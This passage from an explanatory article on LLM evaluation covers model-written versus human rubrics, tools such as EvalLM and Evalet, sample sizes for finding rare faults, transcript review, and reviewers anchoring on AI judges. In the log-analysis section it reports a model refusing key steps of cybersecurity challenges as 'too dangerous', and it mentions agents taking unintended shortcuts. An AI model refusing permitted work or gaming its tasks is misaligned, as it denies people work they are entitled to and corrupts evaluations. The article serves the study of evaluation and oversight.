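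Apart from DeepSeek, the judges gained only 2 to 7 points from writing their own rubrics. They gained another 22 to 28 points with the human-written rubrics. The judges were evidently much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. They still made mistakes with the human-written rubrics, such as flagging that an answer broke an essential requirement but choosing it anyway because its explanation was better.

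Zhang and colleagues also compared human criteria with those generated by five published methods. Depending on the method, the generated rubrics matched 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria (rubric recall), and 54 to 76 percent of the generated criteria matched no human criterion (the hallucination rate). The method with the highest recall started from broad criteria that people had chosen.

"Hallucination" is a harsh name for a model-written criterion that matches none of the human-written ones. When Zhang and colleagues scored 732 model-written criteria for how necessary they were, 17.9 percent got the lowest score, compared with 10.1 percent of human-written criteria. Most of the unmatched criteria were therefore probably not useless. The models did more damage by omitting criteria that people had written.

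In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to notice that the rate was missing, ask for it and avoid calculating from a guess. The model-written rubric checked whether the arithmetic was valid. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3 percent and computed a total. The first answer did better under the human-written rubric, but under the model-written one it failed for having no number and the second answer passed.

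Some users might well prefer a worked example at 3 percent, if the answer stated that assumption. The human rubric reflects a view about how an assistant should behave when it lacks information. A model could handle compound interest correctly and still write a rubric that doesn't reflect that view.

### Did the choice of pairs create the gap?

For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues looked for complex instructions, faulty reasoning, and pairs in which the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. This selection helps explain why two of the judges did worse than chance without a rubric. Models often write criteria such as "thorough" and "well organized", which would reward the same misleading features. On a random sample of answers, the gap would probably be smaller.

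The filter can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same judges were right about 80 percent of the time on the same pairs once they had human criteria. Results on less selective tests also count against model-written rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on three general benchmarks of human preferences. The model averaged 87.0 percent accuracy with no rubric and 78.5 percent with rubrics it wrote itself. No human rubrics were available for these pairs, so the size of the gap between human and model-written rubrics on ordinary pairs is unknown.

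A stronger model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Sun and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 on RubricBench, where it scored 61.1 percent without a rubric and 60.3 percent with one it wrote itself.

### Borrowing criteria from similar questions

One remedy is to show the model what experts wrote for similar cases. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) uses HealthBench, a set of health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. For each new question, it finds the 20 most similar questions in a training set and puts their rubrics into the prompt. The model then writes a rubric for the new question.

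In one case, a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit asked what to do about complications. Without retrieved rubrics as examples, the model wrote sensible but general criteria about danger signs and emergency transfer. With the rubrics, it added practical criteria, such as keeping her hydrated, monitoring her and the baby, and preparing for transport while they waited.

Dhole and Agichtein then scored answers to 300 questions with the generated rubrics and with the physicians' own. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and 0.55 with retrieved ones. Retrieval therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between the unaided model's correlation and a perfect 1. It closed most of the gap in average score. The answers averaged 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics, −0.04 under the unaided model's and 0.41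 under the retrieval system's.

These questions had not been filtered for misleading answers, so the low starting correlation is more evidence that the gap exists outside RubricBench. But the model that wrote the rubrics, Qwen3-14B, was small, and Dhole and Agichtein did not test the method on RubricBench. The method also needs a stock of expert rubrics for similar questions, which a team starting in a new field won't have.

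### Learning criteria from people's preferences

Sun and colleagues start from verdicts instead of rubrics. They argue that models fail because they describe what a good answer looks like, when a judge needs to know what separates two answers that both look good. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, takes about 36,600 pairs of answers with human preferences and asks a model which criteria the preferred answer meets better than the other. The criteria go into a shared bank. To compare answers a and b to a prompt x, the system computes:

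F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

For each criterion i, zᵢ records which answer the judge favors and how clearly, wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the prompt, which is zero for most criteria. Answer a wins if the sum is positive. Training sets the weights so that the answers people preferred win.

The system then returns to the pairs it still gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. It prompts for new criteria that would separate the two answers in each pair, and has a model write plausible but inferior answers as extra examples. After three rounds, the bank holds 1,024 criteria. For each new prompt, the system picks six of them before it receives any answer.

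With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this raised accuracy on RubricBench from 59.0 percent with the model's own rubrics to 82.8 percent. Human rubrics reached 83.1 percent in the same test, so the gap with human rubrics shrank from 24.1 points to 0.3. The same bank worked with four other judges, and accuracy averaged 80.6 percent across all five.

This strong result doesn't show that models can do without people, because human preferences supplied much of what the models lacked. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3 percent, only about 5 points above the model's own rubrics. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which RubricBench also drew on. Sun and colleagues removed training examples with overlapping text, but the remaining pairs may still resemble the test more than a company's own data would. On the three general benchmarks,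 the method was only 0.2 points better than using no rubric.

The learned criteria also have different weaknesses. They scored 83.8 percent on safety questions, against 92.5 percent for human rubrics, partly because only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concerned safety. None of them covered whether an answer did what the user asked. When someone wanted a personal statement polished, the system rated a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten statement.

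### Generating criteria without human labels

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) try to get a similar signal without human preferences in *Rubricon*. They collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model and assume the stronger model's are usually better. A model drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one whose criteria, on average, the stronger model passes more often than the weaker one. The system then looks for gaps, partly by having a model write an answer that satisfies the whole rubric and asking a reviewer what is still missing. Finally, it removes criteria that favor the weaker model or that an evasive answer could pass.

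The resulting scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9 percent better than the best competing method's did. But this approach depends on the stronger model being better in the ways that matter. If a stronger model wrote more persuasive product descriptions but invented customer quotations more often, the system could delete the rule against invented quotations.

Research helps a model write criteria when the requirements are facts it can look up. In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for judging changes to software documentation. A model with internet access studied each code change, compared several attempts at documenting it and drafted criteria, which a model from another family then challenged. On 21 tasks, the rubrics covered 89 percent of the criteria that the projects' maintainers had written independently, with the criteria weighted by importance, which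 is far above the recall on RubricBench. The rubrics averaged 16 criteria, and that length makes matches more likely, but the model could also learn from the code much of what readers would need to know. It would have much less information for a savings question that gives no interest rate.

### What does a diverse set of criteria add?

A team may want criteria from several sources because any one author will overlook something. The simplest way to measure the diversity of criteria is to count the themes they cover. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, the models covered 14 of 17 nutrition themes before anyone had seen an answer, the dietitians 13 and the lay users 12. In mathematics, each group covered 13 of 16. By this measure the groups were about equally diverse, although the experts' criteria were much more specific.

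*FinAutoRubric* (2026) found the same problem in finance. A criterion that an answer should state a company's revenue covers the right topic, but it can catch a wrong answer only if it includes the correct figure. Competing methods matched 47 to 95 percent of the experts' criteria when the expected values were ignored. Qworld, one of the two methods that did best on this measure, agreed least with the experts' scores on all three benchmarks. *FinAutoRubric*'s own method matched 41 to 81 percent of the experts' criteria with the values included.

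Recall measures diversity against a reference list, so it doesn't count a good criterion that is missing from the list. Overlap within a rubric needs a separate measure, and Dhole and Agichtein use the share of all pairs of criteria that are too similar. A rubric with five criteria has ten pairs, so two near-duplicate pairs give it a redundancy of 20 percent. With retrieval, the model missed 41 percent of the physicians' criteria instead of 56 percent, but redundancy rose from 13 to 17 percent.

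Redundant criteria distort scores as well as wasting effort. In the case of the woman in labor, the generated rubric gave 10 points for advising a transfer to a better-equipped facility and deducted 10 for failing to stress it. An answer that left out the transfer could therefore score 20 points lower than one that stressed it, although nobody had decided that the transfer should count double.

### Several people or several models?

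Asking the same model for more criteria adds little. In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 wrote criteria for the same task ten times. The best-matching criteria from different attempts had an average similarity of 0.76 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means the same. On RubricBench, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent when it wrote 32 rubrics instead of 4.

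Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4 percent with two criteria from each human rubric to 85.3 percent with eight. With the model's whole rubric, accuracy was only 58.0 percent. This doesn't show that having more people write the criteria is better. Two annotators wrote each RubricBench rubric separately, and a senior reviewer then kept only the criteria they agreed on. The human rubrics may have worked well because this process removed individual preferences.

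People in different positions seem to add different things, as the dietitians and their clients did. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) imitates this by giving a model several roles, such as a domain expert who won't tolerate plausible errors and a teacher who checks whether the examples are well chosen. Roles can change what a model focuses on, but they can't supply knowledge it lacks, such as a clinical threshold. A direct test would give five people and five different models the same task and count the useful criteria that each additional person or model adds. Szymanski and colleagues had the right groups for this but reported only averages by theme.

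The best evidence for mixing sources comes from comparing the learned criteria with the human rubrics. The two had almost the same accuracy on RubricBench but disagreed about which answer was better in 26.8 percent of pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. At least one was right in 96.3 percent of all pairs. A team couldn't reach that figure automatically, because it wouldn't know which to trust when they disagreed, but it could send those pairs to a person.

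### When more criteria make a rubric worse

Adding criteria can reduce accuracy if the most important one gets too little weight. Sun and colleagues reached 81.5 percent accuracy using only the top learned criterion for each prompt. Using six criteria raised accuracy to 82.8 percent with learned weights but lowered it to 64.3 percent with equal weights. A team that can't set weights reliably may be better off with fewer criteria.

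Tailoring criteria to the question and answer can also matter more than having more of them. In *CriticGen* (2026), people compared nine fixed criteria with rubrics written for the particular question and answer, which averaged 8.4 criteria. They rated the tailored rubrics higher for coverage (4.24 against 4.03 out of 5) and relevance (3.97 against 3.33).

Planting errors is a practical way to find missing and duplicate criteria. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add one clinical error to a copy of an answer and check whether the copy scores lower on the rubric. A team could test criteria for product descriptions the same way, by inserting an invented quotation. If the score doesn't change, a criterion is missing or the judge has failed to apply it. If three criteria fail at once, they probably overlap.

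The value of a criterion that every current output passes is harder to judge. Tkachenko and colleagues leave out basic criteria that any existing model would pass, because they cost money to check and don't help rank models. But a team that wants to know whether a product is safe to release should keep a rule against personal information in outputs, even if no output has broken it yet.

### Who gets asked in practice?

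Teams often consult experts late and briefly. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks in 2025 as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*). The three developers drafted the criteria from best practices they found online. They realized the criteria were generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts, for a total of nine hours of expert time on the criteria.

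The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but most of their edits were small. Some found it hard to remember that their task was to improve the criteria, not the chatbot. They also couldn't see how a change in wording affected the LLM judge's scores, and one asked for a way to test edits live. The team later asked experts to rate conversations using the criteria, but the work was so tedious that the developers and an LLM judge took over.

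The developers also gained influence over which criteria counted. If nearly every output got a perfect score on a criterion, the technical lead suspected it wasn't important and tried another. That makes sense for comparing two models, but it lets a developer drop an expert's requirement because the current models happen to meet it.

Some teams put in much more work. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, a model drafted the rubrics and six experts revised them in two rounds. This took about 150 hours of human work in total. Both teams still gave their experts a draft to edit, which may have anchored them.

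Reviewers of a draft seem to be better at removing criteria than at noticing missing ones. When Li, Cui and colleagues had three researchers review GPT-3.5's criteria for 252 tasks, the researchers deleted 79 percent of the criteria as unnecessary or invalid, but missing criteria made up less than 1 percent of their judgments. On RubricBench, where people wrote their rubrics without a draft, the generated rubrics lacked about half or more of the human criteria. The tasks and models differed, which limits the comparison, but the pattern is consistent with reviewers anchoring on the draft. A 90-minute workshop could guard against this by having the experts spend the first 20 minutes writing their own criteria, before they see the draft.

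## Does help from a model let people examine more outputs?

Someone has to read outputs to discover criteria such as the dietitian's rule against carb cycling, but people who build LLM products often read very few. For *EvalLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who design prompts for such products. All eight judged outputs by hand and tried the prompt on only one to three inputs after each revision.

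One remedy is to have a model judge the outputs while people check its verdicts. Kim and colleagues built a tool for this called EvalLM and reported that its users examined twice as many outputs. Their data show that users got verdicts on twice as many outputs, but not that they read more of them.

### How EvalLM works

A user of EvalLM writes two prompts for the same task, such as explaining a scientific fact to a young child, and chooses some inputs. The tool can also pick varied inputs by grouping similar ones and drawing from different groups. GPT-3.5 produces an output from each prompt, and the user sees the two side by side.

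The user names each criterion and describes it in plain language, or adapts one from a built-in dictionary of criteria from earlier research. GPT-4 then compares the two outputs on each criterion. It writes an explanation, picks out passages as evidence and scores each output out of 10. The tool highlights these passages so the user can check a verdict without reading the whole output.

A separate review tool suggests refining vague criteria, merging those that overlap, or splitting those that cover too much. For example, one user accepted its suggestion to split "Engagingness" into "Simplicity" and "Creativity".

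Kim and colleagues tested whether narrower criteria lead to better verdicts by comparing GPT-4's choices with human votes on 19 writing and role-play requests from MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with people 63.9 percent of the time when it used general criteria, 69.9 percent when it judged overall quality without criteria, and 71.3 percent when it used specific criteria that the review tool had derived from the general ones. Specific criteria therefore gained only 1.4 points over having none. With so few requests and a model from 2023, this result is weak evidence about current judges.

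Two annotators also checked 194 of GPT-4's explanations. Fewer than 1 percent described something that wasn't in the outputs, but about 16 percent brought in a quality that the criterion didn't cover, often the level of detail. A user who reads the explanation, rather than only the score, has a chance of catching that kind of mistake.

### Twelve people with and without the assistant

Twelve people with experience of writing prompts each used two versions of the tool for 35 minutes apiece. The manual version had no review tool, and participants chose the better output on each criterion themselves. In one task they improved a prompt for explaining science to children, and in the other a prompt for suggesting new angles on a news story. The averages were:

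| | Assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs evaluated | 20.42 | 10.08 |
| Prompts tested | 5.00 | 8.42 |
| Criteria at the end | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| Changes to criteria | 22.67 | 13.33 |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 3.92 | 5.58 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.50 | 5.25 |

The "59% fewer revisions" in the paper's abstract seems to be a slip, because participants tested 59 percent as many prompts with the assistant, which is 41 percent fewer. They were about equally satisfied with their final prompts in both versions (5.67 and 5.17 out of 7, a difference that could be due to chance). Nobody else rated the prompts, so we don't know whether the ones that took fewer revisions were as good.

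According to the abstract, EvalLM also led to more diverse criteria. Participants ended up with nearly the same number of criteria in both versions, however, and Kim and colleagues did not count the themes that the criteria covered. The versions differed more clearly in editing, with participants changing 76 percent of the criteria they took from the dictionary when they had the assistant and 17 percent when they did not. With the assistant, they also rated their criteria as clearer (6.42 against 4.92) and perhaps more comprehensive (6.00 against 4.75, p = 0.06). The assistant therefore seems to have helped people tailor criteria to the task, but it is unclear whether it made the criteria more diverse.

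The log counted an output as soon as it had a verdict, so the doubled count in the assisted version doesn't measure how many outputs people examined themselves. GPT-4 gave the verdicts in that version, whereas participants gave them in the manual one. Participants said they checked only some of GPT-4's verdicts, mostly those where their prompt had lost, tied or improved. If they checked fewer than half of the 20 outputs, they examined fewer than they did by hand. The manual count also overstates what they examined, because on average they judged 47 percent of those samples on only some of their criteria, and the log counted these in full.

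Participants found the assisted version less demanding than the manual one and were more confident in their ability to evaluate outputs (6.71 versus 4.96). They rated their trust in GPT-4's verdicts at 4.91 out of 7. Some said they might trust it more than themselves because they hadn't managed to read the whole text, a possible sign of overreliance. The one participant who preferred the manual version felt less in control with the assistant. She kept worrying about GPT-4's feedback and worked mostly on that instead of her own ideas.

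### Scored, glanced at or read?

An output is scored once a person or a model has given a verdict on it. A person may then glance at it, looking at the highlighted passages or the explanation, or read it in full. EvalLM clearly increased the number of outputs scored and probably the number glanced at.

Reading the outputs matters most for finding faults that no criterion covers, such as invented quotations in product descriptions, because a model judge's highlights won't mark them.

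Several studies from 2026 give separate counts for the outputs people labeled and the outputs software scored. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), automated evaluators scored 2,160 attempts by AI agents at airline and retail customer service, and people labeled 120 of them, or just under 6 percent. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labeled 320 chatbot responses because labeling the full set by hand wasn't feasible, and another expert labeled 100 of those. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) had four trained evaluators assess 45 outputs each. Developers often look at fewer during a project. Two EvalGen users, for example, started with 5 to 10.

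### How many outputs are enough?

The earlier calculation for a fault in one output out of 20 works for any rate. If the fault occurs in a fraction p of outputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of meeting it in 10 outputs | Chance of meeting it in 20 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 14 |
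| 10% | 65% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 299 |

Reading 20 outputs instead of 10 raises the chance of seeing a fault that affects 5 percent of outputs from 40 to 64 percent. EvalLM's users went from 10 outputs to 20 on average, but if they read only 10 and left the rest to GPT-4, their own chance of seeing the fault was still 40 percent.

The same formula shows how common a fault could still be when a sample contains no instance of it. If n random outputs are free of the fault, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 20 clean outputs, the fault could still affect up to about 15 percent of all outputs. After 300, the limit is about 1 percent, or as many as 100 bad descriptions in a catalog of 10,000.

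The time a person needs to examine an output depends on the kind of output. The search exercise that Faggioli and colleagues cite needed about half a minute per document, and Szymanski and colleagues allowed roughly five minutes per chatbot answer. Conversations with voice assistants took much longer in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026). Trained annotators compared each conversation with an ideal version, marked speech-recognition errors and counted how many turns the assistant needed to recover. They completed 10 to 15 cases in a six-hour day, or one every 24 to 36 minutes. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts averaged 68 minutes per case when they compared 40 pairs of plans and code for evaluating AI agents, with the agents' own code and records beside them.

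| Material | Minutes each | Time for 59 | Time for 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Chatbot answers | 5 | 5 hours | 25 hours |
| Voice conversations | 24–36 | 24–35 hours | 120–179 hours |
| Agent evaluations | 68 | 67 hours | 339 hours |

One person could look for a fault that occurs in 1 percent of search results in an afternoon, but looking for an equally rare fault in voice conversations would take 20 to 30 six-hour days.

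### Readers miss most errors in long answers

These calculations assume that a reader notices every fault. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested this assumption with chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked the answers for errors section by section, and so did GPT-5. Where the readers disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed the section and decided whether it contained an error.

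A single first reader caught only about 21 percent of the errors in the resulting set, while GPT-5 caught 71 to 80 percent. If a fault occurs in 5 percent of outputs and a reader notices it 21 percent of the time, the reader has about a 1 percent chance of finding it in any given output (0.05 × 0.21 = 0.0105). Reading 20 outputs then gives a 19 percent chance of finding the fault, compared with 64 percent for a reader who never misses it, and a 95 percent chance requires 284 outputs instead of 59. This is only an illustration, because it applies a rate for sections of medical answers to whole outputs, and some faults, such as a stray link in a product description, would be much easier to spot than a wrong dose.

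The true share of errors that readers catch may be even lower, because most errors that neither the readers nor GPT-5 suspected never reached the reviewers. The exceptions were in 35 sections that nobody had flagged, but where the researchers had reason to expect an error because they had prompted the chatbot to make one. On the other hand, the reviewers saw the comments from the readers and GPT-5, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have led them to confirm an error that wasn't there.

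Rating a whole answer hides even more errors. Among answers with three or more sections, most that received the highest possible average rating still had an error in at least one section. A thumbs up for a long answer is therefore weak evidence that every part is right.

When people miss errors in their first reading, they may also reject a good model judge because it seems to raise false alarms. When Cecil and Freedman used only the labels on which all the first readers agreed, 2 percent of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real. After the review, 90 percent did.

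This is better evidence than EvalLM's that a model can help people find faults. GPT-5 pointed to particular sections, which someone then examined, so people didn't have to read more answers. It missed 20 to 29 percent of the errors, including some that readers had caught, so the readers were still useful.

### Reading fragments instead of whole outputs

A tool can also save reading time by showing people only the parts of an output that bear on a criterion. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, Evalet, that extends EvalLM's highlights in this way. It uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to extract every fragment of an output that is relevant to a criterion, label what the fragment does, and rate it as positive or negative. In an explanation of T cells for a young child, for example, "shooting their special microscopic guns" is personification, which makes the text more engaging, but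 it is also war imagery, which may not suit the child's age. The output's score on a criterion is the share of its fragments rated positive.

Evalet then places fragments with similar labels near each other on a map and groups them into named clusters. Someone who opens a cluster of war imagery can see that one output describes T cells as having guns and another compares them to tanks. With ordinary scores, that person would have to read both outputs to discover that they share a problem.

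Ten people who had worked with LLMs tried Evalet and a comparison version that gave one overall explanation for each output. For each task, they had 100 short horror stories or advertisements and 15 minutes to list problems with the outputs and with the model's verdicts. They found an average of 3.4 problems with the verdicts when they used Evalet, compared with 2.3 in the other version. They found fewer problems with the outputs themselves, 2.7 compared with 3.6, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

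Participants also read less with Evalet. The logs recorded them opening an output in detail about 21 times with it and 34 times without it. Evalet therefore helped people check the judge without getting them to examine more outputs. It may still have improved what they found, since they were more confident that they could fix the output problems they listed (5.1 against 3.0 out of 7). In the comparison version, they tended to list broad weaknesses such as poor writing or logic, which are harder to fix than a specific habit such as using war imagery.

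Users can miss faults because of both the extraction and clustering steps. In a separate test, the extraction step found about 90 percent of the sentences that people had marked as errors, so a user who read only the highlights would miss the rest. The clustering step leaves out fragments that don't resemble others, so a fault that occurs once in 100 outputs may appear on the map only as a lone point, with no cluster name to draw attention to it.

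Fragments can also mislead when people read them out of context. For example, Evalet's method marked sentences as harmful in a chatbot's answer to a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop, although they were harmless in that context. Participants said they lost sight of the "bigger picture", such as a story's structure and coherence, and often went back to the full outputs. Kim and colleagues recommend using fragments and whole outputs together.

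### Reading only where judges disagree

Another way to save time is to have several models judge every output and have people read only those on which the models disagree. Figures in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) show how much this would help. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct.

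| | Pairs | Panel's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagreed | 681 | about 251 | 36.9% |
| Models all agreed | 319 | about 29 | 9.1% |

Reading every disputed pair could catch about 90 percent of the panel's errors, but those pairs make up 68 percent of the material. A random sample of 100 disputed pairs would contain about 37 errors, compared with 28 in a random 100 from the whole set. That is a modest gain for running nine judges. Reviewers might be spared more reading on easier material, where the models would probably disagree less often. People also disagreed about most of these pairs, and only 179 of the 1,000 had at least 80 percent of the human votes for one answer.

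A person who read only disputed pairs would never see the 29 errors on which all nine models agreed. If the models made mistakes independently, they would all be wrong on only about 0.02 percent of the pairs on which they agreed. But the models tended to make the same mistakes, and Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried only as much information as about two independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help.

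Disagreements between a person and a model may be more useful to follow up. Cecil and Freedman also ran GPT-5 on MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers in which experts had marked the errors, and sent a group of disputed sections to medical experts for review. The reviewers found errors in 78 percent of the sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original experts had left unmarked. Some of these errors were trivial or outside MedExpert's labeling scope, such as how to classify a cheese, but others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after a prenatal test.

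### Transcripts too long for anyone to read

An AI agent that works for days can leave a much longer record than any chatbot answer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes an agent that tried to write a machine-learning paper. It made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, and together they generated almost 13 million tokens (short pieces of text). Reading all of it would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Finding out how often a fault occurs would require examining more than one run.

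Transect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, places such a run on a timeline. Ordinary code extracts recorded facts, such as when the human operator sent a message, and an LLM labels each step with an activity from a list the evaluators supply. Each label links to the part of the transcript it describes, so a reviewer can check it.

In this run, only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "Hypothesising". The agent may have come up with few ideas of its own, but each output could have only one label, so ideas that came up during other work may not have been counted. A reviewer can use the timeline to find the relevant parts of the transcript, but still has to read them to decide which explanation is right.

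A more serious problem is that the labels for sub-agents describe what the main agent asked each one to do, which may differ from what it did. Sub-agents produced 89 percent of the tokens in this run. Pilditch and colleagues report that the LLM gave the same activity label in all five attempts for 82 percent of the main agent's outputs, but no expert had labeled them independently. The team also did not test whether reviewers find more problems with Transect than without it.

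Automatic labels of an agent's behavior can be quite unreliable. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents school mathematics problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong result, then used automatic detectors to label what each agent had done. When people reviewed the labels, the least reliable ones concerned verification, such as whether an agent had checked the calculator's result (kappa 0.29). A reviewer who used these labels to choose what to read could skip a run in which the agent had accepted a wrong number. Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing the evidence for each label and any human corrections.

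### Dividing up the reading time

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. Reviewers can cover more runs this way, but they can miss an agent that broke a rule halfway through and then finished normally. The paper also suggests looking for surprising cases, such as an agent that succeeded in suspiciously few steps and may have found an unintended shortcut.

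Their own example shows why some reading should come before automation. A model had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges. The team read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the model had refused to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", so the low score partly reflected unwillingness rather than inability. The team knew to look for refusals only because they had read these transcripts. They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that used other words, so they built an LLM judge to look for them.

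Targeted samples like these are good for finding faults but not for estimating how common the faults are. If a team reads only low-scoring outputs and finds a problem in half of them, the rate among all outputs could be far lower. The formulas for n random outputs don't apply to these samples either. A team therefore also needs a random sample, and Dubois and colleagues advise including cases that the automated check did not flag.

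Suppose an LLM judge fails 100 of 1,000 product descriptions and the team has time to read 90. If the team reads 30 of the failed ones at random and finds that 24 are bad, it can estimate that about 80 of the 100 are. It can spend the other 60 readings on a random sample of the 900 that passed. If it finds no bad ones there, by the 3/n rule the rate could still be as high as 5 percent, or about 45 bad descriptions among the 900. Spending all 90 readings on failed descriptions would give a more precise figure for those 100 but no information about the other 900.

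## Does a person who approves a model's verdicts still control them?

A reviewer who reads those 90 product descriptions may see the LLM judge's verdict beside each one, with buttons to accept or correct it. This saves effort and leaves the final decision with a person. But Communications of the ACM warns that people tend to over-rely on machines in this arrangement. One reason is that the reviewer sees the judge's answer first and tends to anchor on it.

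*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls the extreme case the "Rubber-Stamp Effect", in which people trust an LLM's labels without critical oversight. It adds that teams often give reviewers' corrections back to the LLM judge as examples, so labels that the judge influenced shape its later verdicts.

### An experiment with suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this pull in a preregistered experiment. They report 410 crowdworkers in one version of the paper and 350 in another, with about 7,000 annotations in both. The main task used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about community resources and vaccine decisions during the Covid pandemic. Workers chose which of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", applied to each quote. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least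 three chose it.

Schroeder and colleagues compared four groups. The first worked unaided, the second saw a list of tags suggested by GPT-4, the third saw the same list marked as coming from AI, and the fourth used a form with GPT-4's choices already highlighted. The researchers also tested the unmarked list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and with GPT-4's suggestions on 200 quotes from a series of conversations in Boston.

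The suggestions didn't make people faster. On the New York quotes, unaided workers took 54 seconds per quote and the assisted groups averaged 66 to 91. Assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. They reported more confidence in their answers.

The annotators' labels moved sharply toward GPT-4's when they could see its suggestions. Without them, the majority chose only 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. With them, the majority chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the form presented them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8 to 38 percent when the form highlighted those labels. A team that treated agreement between annotators as a sign of quality would have taken that rise for an improvement.

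Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model against the labels people had made unaided and against the labels people had made with that model's suggestions. They used F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that people also gave with the share of people's labels that the model found.

| Label | GPT-4, unaided labels | GPT-4, assisted labels | Llama, unaided labels | Llama, assisted labels |
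|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The averages rose by 0.32 and 0.35 although neither model's labels had changed. The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher learned about New Yorkers. Unaided workers found 4 quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, and workers with GPT-4's list found 19.

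Some of those 15 extra labels may be right, since anyone choosing among 20 labels will overlook a few and a suggestion can remind them. The experiment used the unaided workers' labels as its standard, but those workers agreed only moderately with one another, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from anchoring and how much from better labeling. Experts could settle this by judging the added labels without knowing where they came from. Without such a check, an F1 of 0.79 is poor evidence about the model, because its suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do.

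### Weaker reviewers make the judge look better

Suppose an LLM judge gives 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts and is right on 800. Reviewers accept all the correct verdicts and 100 of the 200 wrong ones. The reviewed labels then match the judge's verdicts on 900 outputs, so the team measures 90 percent agreement even though the judge is right only 80 percent of the time.

If a judge is right on a share a of outputs and reviewers accept a share s of its errors, measured agreement is a + (1 − a)s. The reviewed labels are right on a share a + (1 − a)(1 − s). As reviewers get worse, the first number goes up and the second goes down:

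| Errors that reviewers accept | Measured agreement with the judge | Reviewed labels that are right | Judge's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 10% | 82% | 98% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 98% | 82% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Contaminated labels also distort comparisons between judges. Suppose the team uses the labels from the 50 percent row to test a second judge, which is also right 80 percent of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the first judge's. It will match the labels on 720 of the 900 outputs with correct labels and on 20 of the 100 with wrong ones, or 74 percent overall. The two judges are equally accurate, but the first appears 16 points better because reviewers saw its verdicts.

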